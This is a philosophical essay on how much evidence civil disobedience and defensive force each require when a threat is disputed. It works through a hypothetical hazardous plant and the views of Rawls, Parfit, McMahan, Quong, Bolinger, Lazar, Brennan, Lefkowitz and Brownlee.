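# Civil Disobedience and Defensive Force When the Threat Is Disputed

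## What is being compared, and what would "less warrant" mean?

Civil disobedience is deliberate, principled lawbreaking in protest. Defensive force is harming or physically coercing someone to stop a threat to oneself or others. Philosophers usually treat the two separately, but the same belief can lead to either. People who think that a weapons programme, an oil pipeline or a laboratory developing advanced artificial intelligence threatens many lives may sit down in front of its gates, or they may consider stopping it by force.

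Informed people often disagree about whether the threat is real. It may well be true that the sit-in can still go ahead and the force cannot, because protest needs weaker evidence. But "weaker evidence" and "can go ahead" can each mean several things, and the claim is appealing partly because people switch between those meanings.

### Civil disobedience and defensive force

Henry David Thoreau refused for years to pay his poll tax, in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico, and he usually gets the credit for the phrase "civil disobedience", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. Later writers accept or argue with the definition given by the American political philosopher John Rawls in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from his *A Theory of Justice*. He defined it as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary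 to law", usually with the aim of changing a law or policy. Protesters need not break the law they object to. Someone who accepts the law of trespass may still trespass to protest something else.

Rawls's account of civil disobedience and most others include four features. First, the act is communicative, meaning that protesters use it to ask the majority to reconsider. This distinguishes a sit-in from driving spikes into trees to prevent felling, where any message is secondary. Second, the act is public. Rawls wanted it done openly and with fair notice, but critics reply that notice lets the police prevent the protest. Some count even Edward Snowden's covert leak of US surveillance files as public because he claimed responsibility afterwards. Third, the act is nonviolent, which for Rawls rules out anything likely to injure. Theorists still dispute whether it also rules out damaging property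 or coercing people. Fourth, the protester accepts punishment, at least by submitting to arrest and prosecution, though Rawls allowed that she might still contest the charge in court.

*Civil disobedience* (2015), an entry in a lexicon of Rawls's thought, calls this "as narrow a conception of civil disobedience as one might find". Other conceptions are broader. In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen* (2023), which concerns climate protest, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee defended breaches of law that are constrained, conscientious and communicative, and put those undertaken as a last resort on a par with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat. On the most permissive view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, disobedience can be civil even if it causes massive disruption and destroys property, provided it stops short of paramilitary confrontation.

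The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) sets out three usual conditions for defensive force and the disputes over each. The person harmed must be liable, meaning he has lost his right against that harm, usually through his own conduct. The harm must be necessary, meaning the defender could not prevent the threatened harm by less harmful means. It must also be proportionate, meaning it is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents.

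A defender can sometimes justify harming someone who is not liable to be harmed, because the harm is the lesser evil. The standard example is a bystander who turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. That person has done nothing to lose his right not to be harmed, so the good has to exceed the harm by a wide margin, and many people think that he, or his family, has a claim to compensation.

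### One belief and three acts

Suppose a plant runs a process that may kill thousands of people in the surrounding region. Some specialists expect a lethal accident within a few years. Others, just as well qualified, think the safeguards make one practically impossible. Three people have read the same studies, and all now believe there is roughly a one in ten chance of the disaster unless someone stops the process.

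The sitter sits in the plant's doorway for an hour with a placard, gives the police her name and waits for them to arrest her. The blockader and his friends chain themselves across the gates and keep the plant shut for weeks, injuring no one but preventing everyone from working. The attacker breaks an operator's arm so that the process cannot start.

The sitter's protest has all four features. The attacker used defensive force and must show either that the operator was liable to have an arm broken or that breaking it was the lesser evil.

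It is harder to say whether a blockader is engaged in civil disobedience. Rawls would probably have said no, since he distinguished civil disobedience from "militant action and obstruction" and thought that interfering with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure whether an act is civil disobedience. He wrote that civil disobedience may warn but is not itself a threat. Other writers allow more coercion. Martin Luther King defended nonviolent coercion as a way to force negotiations, and environmental activists occupy land to delay pipelines.

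If the blockader mainly wants to stop the process, he is engaged in preventive direct action, which is lawbreaking meant to stop an activity physically and not only to persuade others to stop it. His blockade is arguably also a mild form of defensive force, because it physically keeps the staff from their work. Calling it "protest" or "force" therefore cannot settle how good his evidence has to be.

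### Three readings of "less warrant"

Epistemic warrant is how well a belief is supported, both by how probable the evidence makes the belief and by how carefully the person formed it. The claim that the sitter needs less warrant than the attacker could therefore mean at least three things.

On one reading, the sitter may act on a lower probability of disaster than the attacker could. For example, a one in ten chance might be enough for the sitter, while the attacker would need nine in ten. This doesn't imply that the sitter may be less careful, since her estimate of one in ten might be excellent. A belief about a threat can itself include uncertainty. While the experts disagree, there can be very good support for believing that the plant *may well* kill thousands, even though there is poor support for believing that it *will*.

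On another reading, "less warrant" means weaker evidence for the same probability. Suppose the probability is one in ten. An engineer might get that number from the accident records of several hundred similar plants. Someone else might get it by splitting the difference between two camps of experts, and a single new study could then move it close to zero or up to a half. On this reading, the sitter could act on the second estimate, while the attacker would need one as well supported as the engineer's. This is often the reading that matters for disputed threats, because threats with a long record of accidents tend to be disputed less.

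The remaining reading is that less checking is enough. Before settling on a belief, a person can check it by reading the critics, putting the argument to someone likely to reject it, and looking for a figure that would refute it. How much she checks can differ from how strong her support is. If a friend hands the sitter a superb dossier and she believes it without reading the replies, she has strong support but has checked almost nothing. The blockader might spend a year checking and find that the evidence is thin.

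We have no reason to expect all three readings to give the same ranking. Protest may even require more checking than defensive force. Someone facing a knife has seconds to decide, and nobody expects her to investigate first. A sit-in usually follows weeks of planning, with time to read the other side's arguments. The attacker cannot claim to have had as little time as the knife victim, because his attack on the operator also took planning. So for both kinds of act, the amount of checking a person owes seems to depend at least partly on how much time they have.

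### Permitted relative to what?

People also use "may" in more than one way. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" in *On What Matters*, and *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, discusses them. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense when it would be wrong if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. Each sense of "wrong" has a corresponding sense of "permitted". Parfit warned that people who fail to distinguish these senses "may needlessly disagree".

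Suppose a sitter reads both camps carefully, weighs them fairly and puts the chance that the plant is dangerous at one in ten. She is mistaken, because the safeguards work and the plant would never have hurt anyone.

Relative to the facts, she trespassed and delayed people on their way to work over a danger that did not exist. That is a small wrong, unless open objection has some value even when the objector is mistaken. Her act is much easier to justify relative to her evidence, which gave her decisive reason to believe there was a one in ten chance of thousands of deaths. An hour's delay seems a modest burden to impose to get people to attend to such a chance. The answer is the same relative to her beliefs, because she believed what the evidence supported.

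Those last two can differ when a protester is careless. Suppose someone at the sit-in heard a rumour that the plant was certain to explode and believed it without checking. The sit-in would have been permissible if her belief were true, so she has belief-relative permission. This doesn't show that she has evidence-relative permission, because the evidence never supported certainty. Any evidence-relative permission would have to rest on the one-in-ten chance of an explosion. If the rumour happens to be true, she also has fact-relative permission, by luck.

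The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-defence describes a case of defensive force with the same structure, called Mistake. A homeowner has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell to ask for the phone, and she aims a shotgun at him. Judged by her evidence, she may shoot, even though the man she is about to kill threatens nobody.

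If the plant is harmless, its attacker resembles her, except that all her evidence pointed one way, while his gave only a one in ten chance that the plant was dangerous. Her case shows that evidence can license force against an innocent person, but it does not extend that licence to someone whose evidence is split.

"Available evidence" is also ambiguous. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes what someone ought to do given the evidence available from what she ought to do given the evidence available *to her*. The two can differ widely when a threat is disputed. If the plant's owners hold unpublished tests showing that the safeguards work, their evidence and the sitter's support different conclusions, and it would be odd to fault her for ignoring results that nobody let her see. But we could reasonably fault her for ignoring published results that she could have found in an afternoon, so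 it still matters whether she checked.

The same article considers whether "wrong" needs several senses, or whether one would do if speakers said what they were taking as given. It finds problems with that proposal too and endorses neither. The choice hardly matters for comparing protest with force, because either way we have to take the same things as given for the sitter and the attacker.

### Justification, right and excuse

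Even with that settled, we can ask for different verdicts. An act is justified if it was permissible, all things considered. A person has a right to act if others ought not to interfere. Such a right can cover unjustified acts, and philosophers then call it a right to do wrong. A person has an excuse if she acted wrongly but it would be a mistake to blame her, or to blame her fully.

Writers on civil disobedience disagree about the right to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls recognised a moral right only to justified disobedience. Joseph Raz replied that a right to act protects people whether they use it well or badly, though he denied that citizens of a liberal state have such a right to civil disobedience, because the law there already protects their political participation. Brownlee derives a right from sincere conviction. Ronald Dworkin defends a weaker right,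 under which others should respect a person who follows her conscience when a law is doubtful, but the state might not be wrong to stop her.

Brownlee treats sincere belief and deep conviction as grounds for an excuse in court. Elsewhere she also argues for a necessity defence, which would justify the act rather than excuse it.

So one can consistently hold that the careful but mistaken sitter had no fact-relative justification, still had a right to protest, and deserves no blame. If the plant is harmless, the attacker seems to have at most an excuse on the facts. It is hard to see how he could have a right to break an innocent operator's arm by mistake.

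### How a false contrast arises

One argument, weaker than it sounds, is that civil disobedience needs less warrant than defensive force because a civil disobedient only has to be sincere, while a person who uses force has to be right about the threat.

Both premises have some basis in the literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says of the principled lawbreaker that she "may not be correct or even entirely reasonable about her convictions". Rawls held that a citizen who disobeys after due consideration acts conscientiously even if mistaken. But these remarks concern what makes an act principled or conscientious. Rawls required far more for an act to be justified, starting with a presumption that the wrong under protest be a substantial and clear injustice. The premise about force reflects the field's usual focus, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of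 the debate about defensive harm has been about fact-relative permission. Protest will seem to need less warrant than force if it is judged by the protester's sincerity while force is judged by the facts.

Swapping the tests reverses the result. If we judge the sitter by the facts and the attacker by his beliefs, the sitter is in the wrong if the plant is harmless, while the attacker may use violence if he is certain that the operator is about to kill thousands. Nobody would conclude from this that violence needs less warrant than a sit-in.

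Those two senses also make warrant irrelevant. Fact-relative permission depends on what the plant will actually do, and belief-relative permission depends on what the person thinks, so it doesn't matter in either case whether her belief rests on a decade of research or a guess. The quality of someone's evidence affects what she may do only in the evidence-relative sense, so the sitter, the blockader and the attacker have to be compared in that sense.

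In one remark, though about war, Rawls does compare different means under the same degree of doubt. He wrote that where a country's right to fight is "questionable and uncertain", the limits on the means it may use are "all the more severe", and acts permissible in clear self-defence may be flatly excluded. This gives some support for letting the sitter act on evidence that would not justify the attacker's use of force. But Rawls does not say how far apart the two thresholds are, and his remark would apply just as well to a mild act of force as to a protest. Any advantage it gives the sitter may therefore come from how little harm she does, rather than from her act being civil disobedience.

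## How sure must one be before using force?

The plant's attacker broke an operator's arm on a one in ten chance of disaster. Whether that chance was high enough depends on how sure a person must be before using force. The ethics of defence offers limited help with this because its main theories mostly concern fact-relative permission, or what is permitted given the actual facts. They bear on evidence chiefly through what they imply about defenders who get the facts wrong. A defender has a strong reason to be surer before acting if a mistake would wrong her victim, or even make her lose her own right not to be harmed, and less reason if she would owe him nothing.

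### What a mistaken defender loses

In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), the philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses a version of the Mistake case in which the frightened resident lunges with a knife at the murderer's innocent twin. McMahan thinks the resident is fully excused, but that the twin may kill him. On his account, a person becomes liable when he acts without objective justification and is morally responsible for the resulting threat of harm to someone who is not liable to that harm and has not consented to it. Good evidence for a mistaken belief doesn't provide that justification. He finds it odd to suppose that a mistake of fact could justify an act, since we ordinarily treat such mistakes as excuses.

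Besides the facts, he considers whether the person could have foreseen the danger, because responsibility requires it. A careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian is liable, because he chose to drive knowing that it carried a small risk to others. A man who is about to press "send" on a mobile phone that a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because he had no reason to suspect that a call could hurt anyone.

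If the plant is about to kill thousands, its operators seem more like the driver than the man with the phone, because they have heard the warnings. They are probably liable to some defensive harm, unless running the plant was justified anyway. They may be liable to less than a deliberate killer would be, since McMahan treats liability as a matter of degree and many of them sincerely believed the experts who said the plant was safe. If the plant is harmless, the operators are not liable to any harm, and the attacker is the one responsible for an unjust threat. McMahan observes that even the resident, who might have had almost no chance of learning the truth in time, at least knew that he was posing a threat and so had to make sure it was not an unjust one. The attacker also knew that he was posing a threat, and he had weeks to find out whether the plant was dangerous.

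One objection to McMahan, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that he treats every mistaken defender as a gambler who should bear the loss when the gamble goes wrong. If the homeowner's evidence is that the man at the door will murder her child, she seems to have a duty to use force, and it seems unfair for her to lose her rights by fulfilling it. The plant's attacker might make the same objection, because he thought he had to save thousands of people. But the objection is strongest for people with one-sided evidence, and his also indicated that he would very likely be hurting a harmless man for nothing.

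Jonathan Quong gives evidence a larger role in *The Morality of Defensive Force*. On his view, as Christie (2022) describes it in *Mortal Mistakes*, a defender is liable if her act was permissible on her evidence only on the assumption that someone lacked a right that he in fact had. The homeowner's evidence permitted her to shoot only because it suggested that the twin had lost his right not to be killed. He hadn't, so she is still liable. The careful driver made no such assumption. Quong thinks the benefits of driving are large enough that nobody has a right against others driving prudently, and he concludes, against McMahan, that the driver keeps his own right not to be harmed.

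Christie objects that this account lets some people escape liability too easily. In one of his cases, Albert sees a runaway trolley that appears about to kill five people, and he diverts it towards Betty because he hates her. The five were never in danger. Albert's evidence justified the diversion as the lesser evil, and a lesser-evil justification doesn't assume that the victim has lost any right, so on Quong's account Albert isn't liable. The philosopher David Clark raises a similar objection about people who wrongly believe that they have a lesser-evil justification.

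When a threat is disputed, a one in ten chance of disaster doesn't show that the operator has lost any right. If that chance permits the attacker to harm him at all, it does so as the lesser evil. On Quong's account, the attacker would then escape the liability that the homeowner incurs, even though she had far better evidence. It is hard to believe that a mistaken attacker should be better protected because his evidence was worse.

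### Signals of threat

Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, asks which defensive mistakes do not wrong the victim, and compares two cases. In the first, Alex follows Dahlia as she walks home at night, stops when she stops, and then rushes at her in an alley. She tasers him, but he only meant to frighten her. In the second, an extraordinarily reliable source mistakenly tells a dignitary that Alishan is a skilled assassin who intends to kill her, and she tasers him when he walks up to shake hands. Most people think Alishan has a serious complaint and Alex has none. Yet the dignitary believed what her evidence supported, and she may have been entitled to be as confident as Dahlia was. Bolinger concludes that a high probability of a threat, however rationally a person arrived at it, cannot be what makes a defensive mistake reasonable.

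Her own explanation begins with how a community shares out the risk of error. If defenders all rely on their own judgement, those who are quick to use force make themselves safer by shifting risk onto cautious people and members of groups whom others tend to find suspicious. A fairer arrangement needs a shared rule about which behaviour allows a defender to assume that she faces an attack. Everyone must know that the behaviour has this effect and normally be able to avoid it without undue hardship. The defender must also have made a reasonable effort to get better evidence, have no evidence that undermines what the behaviour signals, and use no more force than a real attack would have justified.

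Aiming a gun at someone or following a lone woman through a car park can meet these conditions, but local crime statistics cannot. In another of Bolinger's cases, a woman at a cash machine tasers a Black man who is reaching for his wallet, partly because she knows who commits most of the robberies in that neighbourhood. Bolinger thinks she wrongs him, since he could have avoided frightening her only by staying away from cash machines. Bolinger has since developed the approach in a book under the name Jørgensen. According to *Rewriting Rights*, a summary from the American Council of Learned Societies, she argues in it that it is unjust to decide which mistakes were reasonable by evaluating individuals one at a time.

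A disputed threat usually comes with no signal of this kind. The community doesn't treat an operator turning up for his shift as an attack. The case against him rests on studies that he didn't write and may never have read. He is in roughly Alishan's position, except that Alishan's accuser relied on a single trusted source, while the operator's attacker has sources that contradict each other.

The operator could resign. Bolinger would not ask people to give up a permissible project central to how they see themselves, but she excludes projects that threaten other people's rights, and experts disagree about whether the plant does. Still, while they disagree, it cannot be common knowledge that taking a job there exposes a person to defensive force. So if the attacker is wrong about the plant, he has wronged the operator, however carefully he read the studies. If he is right, Bolinger's account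 can still permit defence against a genuine threat, and he needs no signal.

### A formula for the threshold

None of this yields a probability. The simplest way to get one is to compare expected harms. Suppose a guard has a suspected attacker in his sights and can stop him only by shooting. Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is true. Let *H* be the harm the guard does if it is false, and *B* the harm he can expect to avert if it is true. Shooting has the better balance when

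*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving *p* × *H* across gives *p* × (*H* + *B*) > *H*. So, as long as *B* is positive, the guard should shoot only if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If shooting would kill one person and a real attack would kill one, *H* and *B* are equal and the threshold is 0.5, so the guard may shoot if the suspect is more likely than not to be an attacker. If a real attack would kill 8,000 people, the threshold is about 1 in 8,000.

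The formula assumes that a real attacker's death has no moral weight, since it includes only the harm to an innocent suspect. Many theorists discount harm to people who are liable to it, though usually not to zero. If we counted the real attacker's death in full, the guard would need *p* × *B* > *H*, and he could never justifiably kill one attacker to save one victim, even if he were certain the suspect was an attacker. With 8,000 lives at stake, the assumption makes almost no difference, because the threshold only moves from 1 in 8,001 to 1 in 8,000.

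### The objection from enormous stakes

Suppose the police in each of 8,000 cities receive a tip that a man is about to bomb a stadium, and they know that one tip in 8,000 is true. If they shoot every suspect, they will on average kill one bomber and 7,999 innocent people, and save 8,000 spectators. According to the formula, the harm and the benefit are roughly equal, and if the stadiums were slightly larger, the police ought to shoot every suspect.

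Almost nobody will accept that. One reason is that the formula treats an innocent person's death as one more harm to weigh against the benefits, whereas people who believe in rights think he has a claim against being killed that a marginal gain cannot override. Even a lesser-evil justification requires the good to far exceed the harm, and at the formula's threshold the two are equal by definition.

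We might try to repair the formula by giving more weight to harming the innocent. The table shows the threshold when the guard's shot would kill one person, counting that death first as one death and then as 100.

| Lives a real attack would cost | Threshold, innocent death counted once | Threshold, innocent death counted 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 99 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 6 | 95 in 100 |
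| 8,000 | 1 in 8,001 | 1 in 81 |
| 8 million | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 80,001 |

The heavier weight gives sensible-looking answers only in the first two rows, because a large enough threat will outweigh any finite weight we choose. This is especially worrying when people disagree about the threat, since the size of the imagined disaster is often the least certain part. Someone who adds three zeros to the death toll can cut the evidence he needs by a factor of about a thousand. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 8,000 chance from a 1 in 800,000 chance by comparing the views of experts who contradict each other.

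The obvious remedy is to require a minimum standard of evidence, however high the stakes. This requirement would rest on the suspect's right not to be shot on a suspicion that is almost certainly false, which he can reasonably demand that others respect. Some philosophers would require knowledge that he is a threat, while others would accept a high enough probability.

But it is hard to say how high the minimum should be. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) argues that there are insurmountable obstacles to basing moral constraints on killing on the criminal courts' standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. One difficulty is that if a stranger points what may be a real gun at you and there is a 60 per cent chance that he will fire, this standard would forbid you to shoot first. Lazar prefers to build rights and constraints into decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty,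 and his *Duty and Doubt* argues that the central tenets of its simple versions should not deter people who accept such constraints. That does not commit him to the formula above, since a decision theory can give far more weight to wronging someone than to failing to save someone.

Lazar (2017) himself defends one such adjustment in *Risky Killing*, where he argues that killing an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely the killer's act was, at the time, to kill an innocent person. In his example, Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, the chance that anyone was inside was 0.01. In another, she could hear a voice that might have been a television, and the chance was 0.8. Although Bruce dies in both versions, Lazar thinks Allie wrongs him more gravely in the second.

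He gives two reasons, and they apply to the guard differently. The first is disrespect. By going ahead at 0.8, Allie shows that she thinks not killing an innocent person is worth at most 1.25 times the profit from clearing the site. At 0.01, we can infer only that she thinks it is worth at most 100 times the profit. By the same calculation, a guard who shoots at 1 in 8,000 to save 8,000 people may value the suspect's life about as much as anyone else's. This argument therefore has less force against him than against Allie, since he isn't trading a life for profit.

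The second reason is security, by which Lazar means avoiding wrongful harm robustly and not just by luck. The guard does badly here because, if he is willing to shoot at those odds, almost anyone named in a rumour is safe only by luck. Since Lazar holds that graver wrongs are harder to override, *H* in the formula should rise as *p* falls, which raises the threshold. But unless *H* rises without limit, the problem in the table returns when the stakes are higher.

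A strict minimum has its own problem, because in the trolley case the man the bystander kills is *certainly* innocent. If that does not rule out killing him, it seems strange that a 90 per cent chance of innocence should always rule out breaking someone's arm. But the trolley kills the man as a side effect, while the guard shoots his suspect deliberately, which many philosophers think is harder to justify. The bystander also knows that five people will die if he does nothing and live if he turns the trolley.

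So it would be better to have two minimum standards than one. A defender who says that the person he harms is liable needs good evidence that this person is responsible for a real threat. A defender who admits that his victim may be innocent needs good evidence that the disaster is coming and that this harm will prevent it. A larger disaster can justify acting with some doubt, but the defender still needs evidence that it is coming. At one in ten, the plant's attacker clearly fails the first standard. It is less clear whether he fails the second, since a broken arm is a small harm compared with even a one in ten chance of saving thousands of people, if breaking it really would save them.

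### When force makes things worse

It probably wouldn't, because the company would have another operator at the controls by the next shift. *B* is the harm that force is expected to avert if the suspicion is true, which may be a tiny fraction of the harm threatened. *B* also has to be measured against the best gentler option, not against doing nothing. If telling the police would give the 8,000 spectators a 60 per cent chance of survival and shooting the bomber would give them 70 per cent, shooting adds only 800 expected lives.

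*B* can also be negative. Suppose the suspect is a bomber, and shooting him has a 30 per cent chance of saving the 8,000 spectators but a 50 per cent chance of provoking his accomplices into bombing a second stadium just as full. The expected saving is 2,400 lives and the expected loss is 4,000, so *B* is −1,600. No value of *p* can justify the shot, because the left-hand side of the original inequality is zero or less and the right-hand side is never below zero. The surer the guard is that the suspect is a bomber, the more deaths he should expect from shooting.

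A person who uses force therefore needs good grounds for at least two beliefs, one about the threat and one about what force would do to it. People convinced of a threat tend to focus on the first. The second can be harder to support, since it depends on how the police, the public and the other side will react. If there is a serious chance that an attack would discredit everyone who shares the attacker's worry, or move the dangerous work to less careful people, the attacker may not know whether *B* is positive. He can't resolve that uncertainty by learning more about the threat itself.

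### Defence against officials

Many disputed threats are legal. Officials license them, police guard them, and sometimes the state runs them. In *When All Else Fails* (2018), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends a thesis of moral parity, on which a civilian may deceive, obstruct, attack or even kill a government agent in defence of herself or others whenever she could do the same to another civilian. On this view, if a bystander may shoot a masked man who is firing at children in a park, she may also shoot a police officer who is wrongfully firing at children in a car. Brennan therefore rejects the common view that people who object to a legal threat may vote, campaign and perhaps commit civil disobedience, but may not use force against officials as they might against a private attacker.

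On this view, resistance to an official may go further than civil disobedience. Brennan distinguishes civil disobedience, which usually aims to change a law or policy, from defensive action, which aims to stop a particular wrong. A defender need not act publicly or hand herself in afterwards. She also need not try protest first merely because the wrongdoer holds office. She would have to try it if it were likely to work well enough, but only because of the ordinary necessity condition.

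Under parity, someone who would need good evidence before shooting a private suspect needs equally good evidence before shooting an official, and parity does not make that evidence easier to get. Parity also allows an official decision to count as evidence. If competent inspectors with access to unpublished tests have licensed the plant, we should think it less likely that the plant will kill thousands, even if a licence gives nobody immunity. How much less likely depends on how independent the inspectors were and what they examined. If they merely accepted the company's figures, their approval adds very little evidence beyond the company's own public claims.

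## How sure must one be before breaking the law in protest?

The protester sitting in the plant's doorway hurts nobody, so she doesn't have to show that anyone has lost the right not to be harmed. But she breaks a law that her neighbours obey, over a plant that officials have licensed, and she makes people late for work. Philosophers disagree widely about what she must believe, and on what grounds, before she may do that. Some think she has a right to protest even if she is wrong about the plant. Others think she may protest only if she is right, or only if the danger is plain to everybody. Few have considered how carefully she should check whether the plant is dangerous.

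### A right that covers mistakes

Sincerity would be the easiest standard to meet. Anyone who honestly believed that the plant was dangerous would have a moral right to sit in its doorway. The political theorist Tine Hindkjaer Madsen calls theories of this kind belief-relative, because the right depends on what the protester thinks of her cause and not on the cause itself. She argues that a purely belief-relative theory fails if it derives the right from some basic moral value. If protesters have the right because we ought to respect their autonomy, for example, the right can't cover protests that violate other people's autonomy or anything else that matters as much. Respect for autonomy can hardly give a man the right to break the law in order to take the vote away from women, even if he sincerely believes in that cause.

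Madsen's argument counts most strongly against protesters with unjust aims. The sitter aims to save lives, which nobody thinks unjust, and if she is wrong, it is about how the plant works. But the argument still limits what her sincerity can justify her doing to other people.

Lefkowitz (2007), in *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience*, defends a right that covers mistaken protesters, and he doesn't base it on sincerity alone. He accepts that a liberal democracy has authority over its citizens, but he thinks their duty is either to obey the law or to disobey it publicly. As Pizzato (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Civil Disobedience and the Duty to Obey the Law*, people have basic rights, including a right not to suffer bodily harm through other people's negligence, and protecting those rights takes collective action. Citizens disagree about what action to take, so respecting each person's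 judgement requires a vote in which everyone counts equally. But a vote has to end the debate at some point, and the losers can often fairly complain that they might have won with more time or money to spread their arguments. Lefkowitz concludes that the right to take part in politics includes a right to keep contesting the decision afterwards. He thinks this should include some lawbreaking, because that reduces how much luck determines which views prevail.

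A false view can lose through bad luck as easily as a true one, so the right doesn't depend on the protester being correct. She must still "sincerely and reasonably believe" that the change she wants would make the law more just. Lefkowitz takes his idea of reasonableness from Rawls, who thought people can disagree without anyone being at fault, because their different experiences lead them to weigh evidence and values differently. The dispute about the plant looks like this kind of disagreement, because equally qualified specialists have reached opposite conclusions. The sitter would therefore have the right even if the plant were harmless.

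The right is fairly limited, since it protects her only against punishment, by which Lefkowitz means the state's condemnation of her for protesting in this way. The state may still penalize her, an arrangement he discusses again in *In Defense of Penalizing (but Not Punishing) Civil Disobedience* (2018).

Pizzato also objects that even if disobedience makes politics fairer, that doesn't explain why the duty to obey the law gives us no reason to reject a right to disobey. He thinks the argument could establish such a right only by adding the principle that the value of such protest always outweighs that of obedience, and that principle would need its own defence. The principle seems doubtful for protests over baseless fears, which add little to a debate. If protest outweighs obedience only sometimes, the quality of the protester's evidence probably helps determine when.

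### What counts as a conviction

Brownlee bases the right to disobey on conscientious conviction. Bryan (2023), in *The Epistemic Dimensions of Civil Disobedience*, describes two of Brownlee's tests for such conviction that concern a person's beliefs. The first is consistency. If someone campaigns against blood sports but regularly goes fox hunting, we can doubt that he holds the conviction he professes. As part of this test, Brownlee also requires beliefs to meet "minimal standards of intelligibility, internal coherence, and evidential satisfactoriness". The second is openness to dialogue, which requires a protester to be willing to defend her view in public and not to wilfully ignore the replies.

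The evidential standard is low. In her report for a Canadian court, Brownlee lists beliefs that are among the least likely to meet it, such as those of parents who refuse to take a diabetic child to a doctor because they think only prayer should heal, and those of an animal liberationist who poisons factory animals' feed. An estimate of one in ten from published studies easily meets the standard, and an estimate of one in a thousand probably would too.

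The dialogue test can exclude even people with strong evidence. Someone with excellent evidence about the plant fails if she refuses to hear what its engineers say. But she doesn't fail just because she has never come across their reply, so the test doesn't require her to look for criticism.

All this concerns the right to protest. Brownlee holds that a protest is justified only if it has a just cause, is a last resort and is no more severe than the situation needs. She suggests recognising a just cause partly by three signs that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah proposed for practices that future generations will condemn. The signs are that the arguments against the practice are already well known, that its supporters appeal to tradition, human nature or lifestyle instead of giving moral counterarguments, and that they avoid learning facts that would force them to face what they are doing.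 Appiah applied these signs to the damage people are doing to the climate. They fit the plant badly, because its defenders answer critics with studies of their own. That doesn't make the plant safe, and Brownlee offers the signs as only one way to recognise an urgent wrong, but they are of little help to a protester whose opponents argue in good faith.

On her account of last resort, legal methods count as futile if the crisis will outpace them, as a fire will destroy a house while someone throws water on it one bucket at a time. A protester who relies on this account needs evidence about when the crisis will come, as well as evidence that it will come. Two specialists might agree that the plant will eventually fail but disagree about whether it has three years left or thirty. If it has thirty, petitions and elections might well be enough.

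### When the cause has to be right

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz denied that citizens of a liberal state have a right to civil disobedience, but allowed that particular acts of it can be justified there. Whether an act is justified then depends entirely on the merits of the act and its cause. If the plant is harmless, the sitter can't defend her act by claiming a right to be wrong. But Raz thought that people in an illiberal state that denied them a proper part in politics could exercise their political rights as if the law recognised them.

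He and the legal scholar Jeremy Horder would give some legal protection to people who privately refuse to act against their consciences, but not to civil disobedients. Brownlee reports that one of their reasons is that civil disobedients challenge a legislature's authority to decide for the whole community, although the legislature is better placed than ordinary citizens to weigh all the relevant considerations. She replies that legislators also face lobbyists, deadlines and the fear of losing power, and that environmentalists or soldiers on the ground sometimes understand the facts better. Which side is right varies from case to case and depends, as with the plant's licence, on what the officials have seen and how independent they are.

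*Civil Disobedience, Epistocracy, and the Question of whether Superior Political Judgment Defeats Majority Authority* (Madsen 2020) compares civil disobedience with epistocracy, rule by those who know most, because both involve the idea that better political judgement can defeat the majority's authority. If the sitter's protest rests on that idea, she needs a reason to trust her judgement over the majority's. She may have one if she has read the studies and most voters haven't. But after reading them she puts the chance at one in ten, which is far from showing that the majority got it wrong.

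Rawls's restriction of civil disobedience to substantial and clear injustices is harder still to meet. He thought protest was likely to succeed only if the majority could recognise the wrong by principles it already accepted. Racial segregation qualified in his view but economic inequality did not, partly because informed people can reasonably disagree about what an economic policy does, which makes its unfairness harder to establish. A disputed threat has the same problem. Everyone accepts that nobody may carelessly kill thousands of people, but they disagree about whether the plant will cause those deaths.

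Dworkin drew a similar line, and thought protests against nuclear weapons unjustifiable to the extent that they rested on judgements of policy and not on principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Robert Goodin replied that the distinction between justice and policy is flimsy, and that civil disobedients should be able to pursue the common good. Madsen also drops the restriction, arguing in UA Magazine (2019) that civil disobedience is justified against high-stakes political decisions, including policies that increase greenhouse gas emissions. Her standard would allow many protests that Rawls excluded, but it wouldn't settle the case of the plant, because people who disagree about the danger also disagree about whether the stakes are high.

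Rawls may also have been less restrictive than he seems. Jubb (2019), in *Disaggregating Political Authority*, points out that Rawls's restrictive conditions apply only in nearly just societies, and that his criteria for a nearly just society are extremely demanding by the standards of most countries today. If so, a protester in an ordinary democracy may not have to meet the restrictive conditions.

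### Bryan's duty to check

Bryan begins with protests against public health measures during the Covid-19 pandemic. Some protesters broke limits on gatherings, occupied the offices of media companies or refused to pay taxes. A Canadian campaigner who wouldn't give his vaccination details in a coffee shop compared himself to Rosa Parks. At least some participants believed the pandemic was a hoax, or that politicians and businesses were using it to bring in radical social control. Many people criticised the protests for spreading disease, but Bryan thinks some protesters also did wrong by burdening their fellow citizens without taking enough care over whether their own claims were true.

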